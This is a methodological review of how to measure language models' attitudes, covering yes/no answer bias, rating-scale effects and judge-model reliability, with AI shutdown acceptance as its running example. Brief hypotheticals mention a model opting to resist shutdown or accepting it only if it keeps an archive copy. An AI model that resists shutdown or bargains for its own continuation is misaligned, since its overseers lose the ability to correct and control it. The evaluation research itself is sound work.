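An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5's two yes rates added up to only 0.09. It answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. With letters in place of words it showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its bias was towards the word "no" and the last option rather than any particular tendency to reject things. This is much better evidence for a pull towards "no" than Braun's comparison, but it applies only to particular models. Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", and so did GPT-5.4 mini when it reasoned. Also, only 43% of Sonnet 4.5's sets of matched yes/no answers were complete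 enough to use, and its result with letters covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

With neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest verdict attachment of any configuration (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). An ordinary test with reversed questions would not detect this, because the model's apparent bias is indistinguishable from zero. The attachment appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in full, at all three levels of reasoning, and ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. Several other recent models, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, had a smaller attachment.

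The two results for Luna are hard to reconcile. In a yes/no question the affirmative verdict is always the word "yes", so a pull towards that verdict should also raise the word term, but Luna's word term was −0.03. Perhaps a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" cancels it, which would fit Huang's description of a verdict pull hidden beneath a near-zero word term. But when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", and either could stand for yes, Luna leaned towards "I do" by 0.29, which doesn't fit well with a strong attraction to negative words. The preference for the affirmative may appear mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

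How the question is reversed also matters. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" changes one word, while Cheung and colleagues' pairs mostly restate the whole question, as in "Should the system accept the shutdown?" and "Should the system resist the shutdown?" When Huang repeated the experiment with restated questions on three configurations, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that include zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. The apparent bias of the two Claude models grew, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. Luna's headline figure of +0.42 therefore applies only to the approve/oppose wording, a limit the paper's supplement also states.

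Answering "no" to both questions can also be coherent, since a person with no view neither approves nor opposes. Huang accepts that yes/no data can't fully rule out this explanation, but gives three reasons to doubt that it accounts for the word term. The models nearly always chose one course of action when they answered in their own words. The pull towards "no" collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced the words "yes" and "no", although the verbs in the questions stayed the same. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but had a word term near zero, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 and had the largest word term. These reasons seem fairly convincing for Sonnet 4.5, but less so for models with small biases.

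Nearly every configuration showed some form of bias. Of 276 estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out effects below 0.05, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they rest on at most 18 dilemmas, however many calls were made. No fixed correction would work for all the models, because the direction of bias also varied. In the yes/no questions, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last.

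### Why a small bias can mislead

To find out where the bias appears, Huang estimated each model's stance without using yes/no answers. He had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, under 24 conditions that combined two numerical ranges, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus the average rating of the alternative, both converted to a range from 0 to 1, so it is zero when the averages are equal. If a model rates the cost–benefit course at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.3, θ is 0.5.

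Ratings appear more stable than yes/no answers. Across equivalent versions of the rating question, θ varied with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while biases in the yes/no format reached 0.9. These figures aren't quite comparable, however, because one is a standard deviation and the other an average shift, and an error shared by all the rating questions would not affect the standard deviation. Huang also limits the scale to comparisons within a model. A θ of 0.5 from Claude need not express the same strength of support as a θ of 0.5 from GPT.

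With θ in hand, he extended the yes-rate formula p = σ(θ/s) by an offset m:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)  and  p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The offset m is how far the format shifts the answer, in units of θ, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. Suppose m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b = −0.46. At θ = 0.4, b is −0.22. At θ = 0.8, both probabilities are above 0.95 and b is −0.04. The model is equally susceptible in all three cases because m is the same, but the bias is easy to see only when the model is nearly undecided, so a test that uses questions with obvious answers will detect almost none of it.

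A near-zero average can have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a fitted word offset of −0.03. Nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for it, so a large offset would probably have shown, though its interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near a tie. Its average word bias was −0.06, but the fit implies a bias of about −0.5 on an evenly balanced question, with a very wide margin of error. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly from one answer to the other (s = 0.03) that the data barely constrain its offset.

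Every call ran at temperature 1, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so s does not simply reflect the sampling setting. The fit is limited by its assumption that the offset is the same size in both directions. For the most biased configuration, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the fit could also determine only the direction of the word offset, not its size.

Huang tested the fitted values on ten new dilemmas, using only Haiku 4.5. He fixed the predictions before decoding any of the new yes/no answers. On average they were close, at −0.44 against an observed −0.49 for the word and −0.37 against −0.32 for position. They were poor for individual dilemmas, where they correlated with the results at 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate than the fit.

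### What reasoning changes

Models don't always reason when reasoning is turned on. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 generated no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its calls, and Sonnet 4.6 generated none in 96.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. An evaluator who compares "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" has to check that the model reasoned in the first condition.

Where it did, the large biases shrank. Apparent bias went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5, and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. But the components didn't always shrink together. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect (−0.13 to −0.02) but barely changed the word effect. GPT-5.4 mini went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one. Luna's apparent bias stayed around −0.08, while its verdict attachment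 fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. A test that only reversed the questions would not detect that improvement.

Some of the gain from reasoning may come from firmer answers rather than resistance to the format. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning cut the word offset m from −0.42 to −0.17, but s fell by about the same proportion, from 0.38 to 0.14. The ratio m/s, which determines the bias on an evenly balanced question, therefore hardly changed, and the fitted values imply a bias of about −0.5 on such a question with or without reasoning. Haiku's average bias fell largely because it was closely divided on fewer questions.

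Hosted models can change under the same name, so comparisons over time also need care. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes/no bias stayed at −0.273. Huang couldn't identify the cause. He collected the maximum-reasoning answers for Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks after the others, so the date may explain part of the difference in that model.

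### First-token probabilities and written answers

All these results depend on reading the answers correctly, and the 2023 chat models that Wang and colleagues tested often wrote an answer that differed from their most probable first token. Small details of the prompt also mattered in models of that period. Shu and colleagues found that a single space after the final colon cut Falcon-7B's share of valid first tokens from 100% to zero. The problem seems much smaller in newer models that are plainly told to answer yes or no. In Braun's data, 99.4% of the yes/no replies contained only the word itself and perhaps a full stop. Most recently, Huang compared the probabilities of the answer tokens with the frequencies of sampled answers in two open-weight models. If sampling merely draws from those probabilities, the two sets of log-odds should rise together with a slope of 1. He found slopes of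 1.00 for Nemotron-3-Nano and 1.11 for Qwen3.6. This is a small sample of models, and neither result covers prompts that a model tends to answer with a paragraph.

Written answers can also be lost when a parser fails to extract them. Huang's parser failed on 2,400 of 6,912 yes/no answers from Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning. All but one of these were valid answers in bold or italics with a full stop inside the markers. The parser read 75% of the answers on dilemmas where the model had a clear leaning, but only 54% on the closer calls, where biases show. Including the lost answers reduced the estimated apparent bias from −0.18 to −0.13.

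### Leaving out the answer code

In Huang's last test, the models had no yes, no or labels to choose from and had to state in their own words the single course of action they would take. Two judge models from different families then recorded whether each reply chose the cost–benefit course, the rule-following course or neither clearly. They classed 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, which came from 21 configurations, as clear choices. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply made a clear choice, not which course it chose. Huang also checked 120 difficult cases by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. On whether a reply made a clear choice, he agreed with one judge in 88% of cases and with the other in 78%.

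The models committed to a single course of action so often partly because the instruction demanded one, which left little room for answers that weighed both sides.

Huang correlated the free-text choices with the ratings across dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was 0.87. The stance z from the reversed yes/no questions correlated with the free-text choices equally well, which suggests that yes/no answers carry usable information about a model's stance if the evaluator asks in both directions and averages the answers. A correlation of 0.87 shows that the methods rank the dilemmas in much the same order by how much the model favours the cost–benefit course. The methods could still disagree on how strongly the model favours that course, or on which option it favours when the call is close.

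## What distorts a model's ratings on a numerical scale?

Two opposed yes/no questions can show which side a model favours, but they are a poor measure of how strongly. Ratings should capture strength better, since a model can rate the shutdown statement 60 or 85, but the number it gives also depends on the scale. Even Huang's fairly stable ratings changed when he altered only the range, wording or direction of the question.

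### The number of points

Human studies mostly favour short scales. Dai and Wang tested scale length on models in a paper first titled *Rescaling Confidence*. The models answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematical word problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, all with known answers, and then rated their confidence in each answer. In all but one extra test, the scale ran from no confidence to absolute certainty. The six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two from the Llama 4 family and two from Qwen3. The comparison of scale lengths also included Llama 3 8B.

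A good confidence rating is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. To measure this, Dai and Wang called a rating high if it was above 90% of the range (or 95%, in a second version) and computed

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Meta-d′ is Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the share of correct answers with a high rating, F is the share of wrong answers with a high rating, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. If 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones get a high rating, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. If the ratings are unrelated to correctness, it is zero. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which is meant to measure how much information was available, gives an efficiency ratio, where 1 means that the ratings reflect all of that information.

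| Efficiency ratio | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale, which has 21 points. They did worst on the 0–5 scale, whose six points fall within the five to seven that Dai and Wang give as optimal for humans. The gain from 0–100 to 0–20 was modest, between 0.03 and 0.08. Raising the temperature for two of the models did not change this gain.

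The ratio is hard to interpret because Dai and Wang's formulas compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, whereas d′ usually comes from task performance alone. The fixed threshold may also explain part of the 0–20 scale's advantage, because both 19 and 20 count as high on that scale, while only the top rating does on 0–5 and 0–10. Dai and Wang's other main measure, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, also favours 0–20 for each of the six main models, which makes the result more believable. The contrast with people is less direct than it looks, because the human studies judged scales largely by how repeatable the answers were.

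### Favourite numbers

A 101-point scale did worse than a 21-point one, probably because the models used so few of its points. They gave only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Most common rating (0–100) | Share of its ratings | Correct when it gave that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
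| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

Multiples of five are 21% of the numbers from 0 to 100 but made up 89% to 97% of the ratings. On the 0–20 scale, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 61% of the time on the general-knowledge questions, but its ratings were more varied, with 2.85 bits of information compared with 1.48 on the 0–100 scale.

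Unusual ranges weakened the models' habit of choosing multiples of five but didn't remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, and 9% to 21% of the answers fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), the models still gave numbers near the top, and the efficiency ratio fell for all six models. In GPT-5.2 it fell from 0.92 to 0.69. A model that writes 90 out of habit gets a converted rating of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 100, but (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100.

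Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often numbers occur in training text. In two models, they found that the probabilities of the number tokens favoured multiples of five about as strongly as the ratings did. However, those probabilities generate the ratings, so the match doesn't show what causes the clustering.

All these results concern confidence, so applying them to attitudes is an inference. The clustering seems likely to carry over, because it appeared in every model and on every range. Evaluators can check for it by counting the different numbers a model uses. The case for using 0–20 to measure attitudes is much weaker, because the shutdown statement has no answer key and an evaluator therefore can't compute meta-d′ for it.

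### Midpoints and "don't know"

People tend to choose a middle option when the scale has one. They may also move towards the middle when "don't know" is missing, an effect called *opinion floating*. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested both effects on nine models, the largest being Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, made ten changes to the wording or the answer options, and asked each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

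They added a middle option to scales with an even number of points and removed it from scales with an odd number. Each of the nine models gave an average answer 0.16 to 0.53 points closer to the centre on the five-point scale than on the four-point one. If anything, this understates the effect, because adding a neutral option to a four-point scale moves every other label half a point further from the centre. Between 10 and 11 points, adding the midpoint moved the average answer towards the centre for six models and away from it for three.

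Removing "don't know" had less effect. The largest models barely changed, while Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B showed a weak tendency to move towards the centre.

A midpoint may attract answers from models that would otherwise lean one way. Even so, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) keeps a labelled neutral point for items where a model has no consistent tendency.

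### Labels and signs

Survey researchers generally advise putting a verbal label on every point, because people otherwise have to guess what the middle numbers mean. It is less clear whether labels help models. The 25-model instrument labels all five points, but mainly to match the human questionnaire it is compared with, so that differences between human and model ratings can't come from the answer format.

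The number or letter beside each option also affects a model's answers. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.12 points lower on openness and 0.14 lower on extraversion when the options had Arabic numerals than when they had letters or Roman numerals. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on an American census survey and found that they tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A.

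Some researchers have the model answer in words instead of digits or letters. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires an exact phrase such as "Somewhat like me". This removes any preference for a digit or letter, but the model could still prefer a particular phrase, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the word "no".

Minus signs change how people read a scale. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues gave people scales with the same verbal endpoints, numbered either −5 to +5 or 0 to 10. People chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative, probably because they read 0 as the absence of a quality and −5 as its opposite. In 2007, Tourangeau and colleagues found a similar shift towards the positive end when they numbered a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews this work and varies the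 sign of the numbers given to models, but those models score texts rather than report attitudes.

There seems to be no comparable test of models' own attitudes. If models showed the same effect as humans, a model that rates the shutdown statement 3 on the unsigned scale might choose −1 on the signed one instead of the equivalent −2. Its converted rating would then rise from 0.30 to 0.40 even though its attitude hadn't changed.

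### Direction and order

The order of the options and the meaning of the numbers are separate choices. A researcher can print "5 = strongly agree" first or last, and can also make 1 mean strong agreement. Many tests change both at once.

People tend to favour the first options when they read a questionnaire and the last options when they hear it read aloud. Rupprecht and colleagues expected models to behave like readers but found the opposite. When they reversed the list, moving the first option to the end, all nine models chose that option more often. The increase ranged from 5% to just over 2,000% (in Llama 3.1 8B).

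Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from last place to first. Qwen 2.5 refused or gave an invalid answer in 40% of the original interviews but only 8% of the reversed ones, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 19% to 2%. The option that moved to the end may therefore have gained partly from "don't know" and not only from the other end of the scale. That still fits a preference for the last option, but it makes the size of the shift in attitude ratings hard to judge from the counts. The paper is also inconsistent about how the reversed options were numbered. In its example, "very important" keeps the number 1, but its description of the method renumbers the options.

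After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50% and Llama 3.2 1B on none. An exact match over 25 answers is hard to achieve for a model whose answers vary. If a model picks each of two options half the time, two sets of 25 answers to the *same* prompt will have the same distribution only 11% of the time. The small models' poor results therefore reflect both sensitivity to the prompt and randomness.

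The same problem affects the paper's advice to use shorter scales. Averaged over the ten changes, seven of the nine models had fewer exact matches on ten-point questions than on four-point ones. But the two scales were used for different questions, and random answers match less often on a longer scale.

Reversing only the meaning of the numbers seems to affect a recent model less. When Dai and Wang made the bottom of the scale mean certainty, GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio on the general-knowledge questions fell by 0.03 on both the 0–100 and 0–20 scales.

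A common remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two answers, as *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) does. The average can mislead if the order effect is large. A model that always picks the last option rates the shutdown statement 5 in one order and 1 in the other, and the average of 3 looks like neutrality. Similarly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that once they randomised the order, the models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. Their models date from 2023 or earlier and the questions weren't about attitudes, so current chat models may well do better. Evaluators should still report the gap between the two orders alongside the average.

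### Stable totals and unstable items

By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores were fairly stable over 2,500 versions of a questionnaire. They also varied the direction of the scale, and none of the five trait scores moved by more than 0.16 points.

Each of those scores is an average over eight to ten items. If a change of format shifts the ratings of nine items independently, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, their average shifts with a standard deviation of 0.9/√9 = 0.3. Including items with opposite wording reduces the error from a tendency to agree. Suppose a model leans towards agreement by 0.5 points on every item, and agreement counts towards the trait on five of the nine items and against it on the other four. The lean then adds only 0.5 × (5 − 4)/9 ≈ 0.06 to the score. The average rating of many items can therefore be reliable even if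 the rating of the shutdown statement alone is not.

Averaging over prompts hides some failures. About 3% of the 2,500 prompt versions produced a clearly different personality profile for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nearly all of these combined Arabic numerals, a descending scale (where 1 means strong agreement) and a prompt in Arabic or Chinese. None of these features had a large effect on its own.

The stability was also less general than the abstract suggests. In the paper's appendix, GPT-4-Turbo's trait scores vary across prompts with standard deviations of 0.72 to 0.87, about as much as scores vary between people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found models less consistent than people across variants of the same questionnaire.

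### Averaging over the number tokens

An earlier study found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores changed with the instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the earlier study took the model's most likely answer, while they took the average.

For a single item, the most likely rating can change much more than the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.51 and "5" a probability of 0.49, and a trivial change to the prompt swaps the two. The most likely rating jumps from 4 to 5, while the average moves only from 4.49 to 4.51. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) uses this average to score company reports because a single sampled number is noisy. For a model's own ratings, the average also gives values between the points of a five-point scale.

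The calculation can go wrong if a rating takes more than one token. Some models write 10 as "1" followed by "0", so on a 0–10 scale the probability of "1" covers ratings of both 1 and 10. A minus sign may also be a separate token. For models that reason before they answer, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so evaluators still need several runs. The average also doesn't correct for a preference for round numbers or for the last option, since both already affect the probabilities.

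### Two models with an average of 5

Suppose two models each rate the shutdown statement 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. One answers 5 every time, while the other answers 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Both average 5, which converts to 0.50, but only the first is consistently neutral.

The standard deviation distinguishes the two sets of answers, at 0 for one and 5 for the other, and so does a count of each answer. Comparisons between models and people can also depend on which summary researchers use. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found only a weak correlation between mean-squared distance and KL divergence, two common measures of how far models' answers are from people's. KL divergence compares whole distributions.

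For the second model, an evaluator also needs to know what produced the zeros and tens. If the model answered 10 whenever "completely agree" was printed last and 0 whenever "completely disagree" was, its answers reflect only the order of the options and are no evidence of its stance. If it gave both answers equally often in each order, it may be switching between two readings of the statement. The overall average and standard deviation are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to report the count of each rating, and of refusals, separately for each version of the prompt.

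## How reliably can answers in free text be scored?

Free text avoids most of the distortions described so far because the question offers no numbers, midpoint or last option. Scoring can reintroduce them, since someone has to decide what each reply means, and a judge model that grades replies from 1 to 5 is itself using a rating scale.

### From a reply to a number

Suppose a researcher has collected 1,000 replies to the question "Should an AI system accept being shut down when its operators ask?" The first step is to define the categories, which might be "supports", "supports with conditions", "opposes", "no clear position" and "refuses to answer". "No clear position" and "refuses to answer" should be separate, because a reply that weighs both sides without choosing still addresses the question. Without these two categories, coders would have to count such replies as support or opposition,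 and models tend to abstain more often in free text than with fixed options.

The coders should also settle doubtful cases before they start, such as the model that accepts shutdown but asks for an archive copy.

Two people then code the same sample independently, compare their codes, clarify the rules and code a new sample. If they still disagree often, the rules don't provide a clear standard for a judge model either. The judge model then codes all 1,000 replies, and the researcher compares its codes with human codes on a few hundred replies that weren't used to write the rules. The final number is usually a share of replies, such as the percentage that support the statement.

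### Measuring agreement

Say a person and a judge model code 100 replies as supporting the shutdown statement or not.

| | Judge: supports | Judge: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supports | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Person: does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies. But two coders who handed out labels at random in these proportions would also agree fairly often, on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of replies. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used:

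κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Similar rates of agreement can come with quite different kappas. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes/no verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. Two judge models in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on tool-using agents, agreed on 87.9% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.61. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement in the first case and 69% in the second.

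Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give a more extreme example. If two raters both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time, they should agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% observed agreement is slightly below chance. The same imbalance arises when nearly every model endorses a statement. Kappa can then be low even though the judge makes few mistakes, so it helps to publish the table of counts as well.

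Plain kappa also penalises a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. For graded scores, researchers use weighted kappa or a related statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which can penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

### How coding errors bias a result

Kappa doesn't show which way the errors push the result. For that we need two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supportive replies that the judge codes as supportive, and *specificity* is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. If π is the true share of supportive replies, the judge reports

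p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

If true support is 20% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, measured support is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27, or 27%. The judge misses 1 percentage point of real support but adds 8 points of false support, because replies that don't express support are four times as common and are misclassified twice as often. This error is systematic, so scoring more replies wouldn't reduce it.

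The bias depends on the true share. With the same judge, true support of 90% is measured as 86.5%, and true support of two-thirds is measured correctly because the two kinds of error cancel. The errors also shrink differences between models. If true support is 20% in one model and 40% in another, the measured shares are 27% and 44%, so a 20-point difference becomes 17 points.

Solving the equation for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes for judge models:

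π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected share is (0.27 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers estimate both error rates from replies that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the researcher hand-codes 100 replies, 20 of them supportive, the corrected result for 1,000 judged replies is 20%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The uncorrected 27% has a margin of under 3 points, so it looks more trustworthy than the corrected figure.

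These biases occur in practice. On one set of expert-labelled yes/no criteria in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), the judges answered yes 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the human labels. Keeping only the criteria on which the judges agreed with each other raised agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.74 but didn't fully remove the mismatch, since judges can agree by making the same mistake.

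*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the reported share moves the corrected share by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged none of the problems in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. The formula could not raise the reported rate of 0%, and only human labels could show how much the judge had missed.

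The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified whether items from different reviewers of a paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97 on 164 hand-labelled pairs, and the correction applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. When measuring attitudes, this assumption is risky if the replies come from different models. Suppose two models both support shutdown in 20% of replies, but the judge's specificity is 0.90 for the first and only 0.80 for the second, which hedges more. The judge will classify 27% of the first model's replies and 35% of the second's as supporting shutdown. Evaluators who compare models should therefore hand-code a sample of replies from each.

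### Recording a decision or grading its strength

Judges are most reliable when the reply states its answer. In Huang's free-text test, two judges only had to record the stated choice, and they agreed on 99.3% of replies.

Grading the strength of an attitude is harder because the reply rarely states it. For example, "Yes, it should comply" and "Yes. Operators must be able to stop a system they no longer trust, though I'd allow a short delay if someone's life depended on it" both support shutdown. The first is unconditional but gives no reasons. The second argues for shutdown but makes an exception, so one judge may score it higher for its conviction and another may score it lower for its condition. A five-point scale also has four boundaries between scores instead of one, so more replies fall close to a boundary.

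Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar contrast between tasks. Six judge models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give nearly the same scores and the items differ clearly from one another. On a 0–5 scale, the panel of models reached 0.97 for the similarity of two sentences and 0.96 for toxicity, but only 0.63 for the quality of chatbot answers and 0.57 for the quality of summaries. The human panel reached 0.90 and 0.93 on those last two tasks.

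Averaging over twelve people but only six models favours the humans, but it doesn't explain the gap. For summaries, reliability still works out to about 0.53 for a single person and 0.18 for a single model. On moral scenarios, which are closer to attitude items, panel reliability was about 0.95 for both humans and models. That is encouraging, though the raters were scoring test items, not a model's stance.

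### Pass/fail or 1 to 5

Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products, recommends pass/fail verdicts over 1-5 ratings in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). He argues from practice and reports no experiment. He writes that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and choose middle values to avoid hard decisions. He also holds that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference, and that several yes/no checks track gradual progress better.

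In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judge models agreed with people more when they graded pass/fail than when they could also give partial credit. Three models checked research reports against written criteria under both schemes. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by macro F1 (which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this gap is due to chance, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three. If we rescale the results so that guessing counts as 0, the gap is smaller, but agreement is still higher for pass/fail, at roughly 0.43 to 0.52 compared with 0.29 to 0.35.

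*AgentJudgeBench* recommends keeping the middle verdict (0.5). Recoding these verdicts as pass or fail produced a ranking of the judges that had almost no relation to the original one (a rank correlation of 0.03). However, the recoding counted every 0.5 as correct, so judges that used it often were bound to gain. GPT-5.4, which gave a 0.5 in 28.2% of cases, gained 11.9 points. The change in ranking shows that results depend heavily on the recoding rule, as they did with neutral survey answers, but it does not show that three levels measure better than two.

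A judge can give different verdicts on the same text even when it only has to choose between pass and fail. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same summaries. When the judges labeled each summary as consistent with its source or not, Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. With ratings from 1 to 5, the last two models were fairly consistent about a summary's coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about its fluency. The quality being judged seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of options, though the two formats covered different tasks.

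Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the yes/no task by 1 to 3 points, but a majority vote can't remove an error that all three runs share. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of twelve judge models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. Yet their scores were too harsh or too lenient in ways specific to each judge, and repeated scoring made these biased estimates more precise without correcting them.

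In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 candidate answers in several formats to select the best answer to each prompt as training data. With pass/fail verdicts, two or more answers tied for the top score in 77% to 78% of prompts. A 0–100 scale gave the equivalent of only 7 to 12 equally used levels, but that was still two to three times as many as a 1–5 scale gave.

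Which format looked most reliable depended on the statistic. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two judges rank the answers. Pass/fail came first under a version of tau that discounts ties and last under one that counts ties against the format. Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned 66 models on the selected data and detected no difference between the formats in the results, so the extra levels didn't demonstrably help in selecting training data.

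Husain's claim about sample size holds only under certain conditions. In the earlier example, yes/no answers needed 385 replies per model and accurate ratings needed 245. Graded scores would lose this advantage if the judge added random noise to them with a standard deviation of about 0.11, just under half a step on a five-point scale, but made no errors in its pass/fail verdicts. A judge that noisy would probably get some verdicts wrong too.

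His advice to use several small checks has better support. The benchmark *OpenBioRQ* (2026) first had judges score answers to biomedical questions on a few abstract dimensions. Replacing these with a fixed checklist for each question raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The checks weren't binary, since they allowed a "partial" verdict, and the comparison was only between models. A checklist for the shutdown item could include whether the reply says the system should comply, whether it names an exception and whether it asks for a delay. Judges can agree on those facts more easily than on whether the strength is 3 or 4, but the total measures strength only if the researcher can justify the list.

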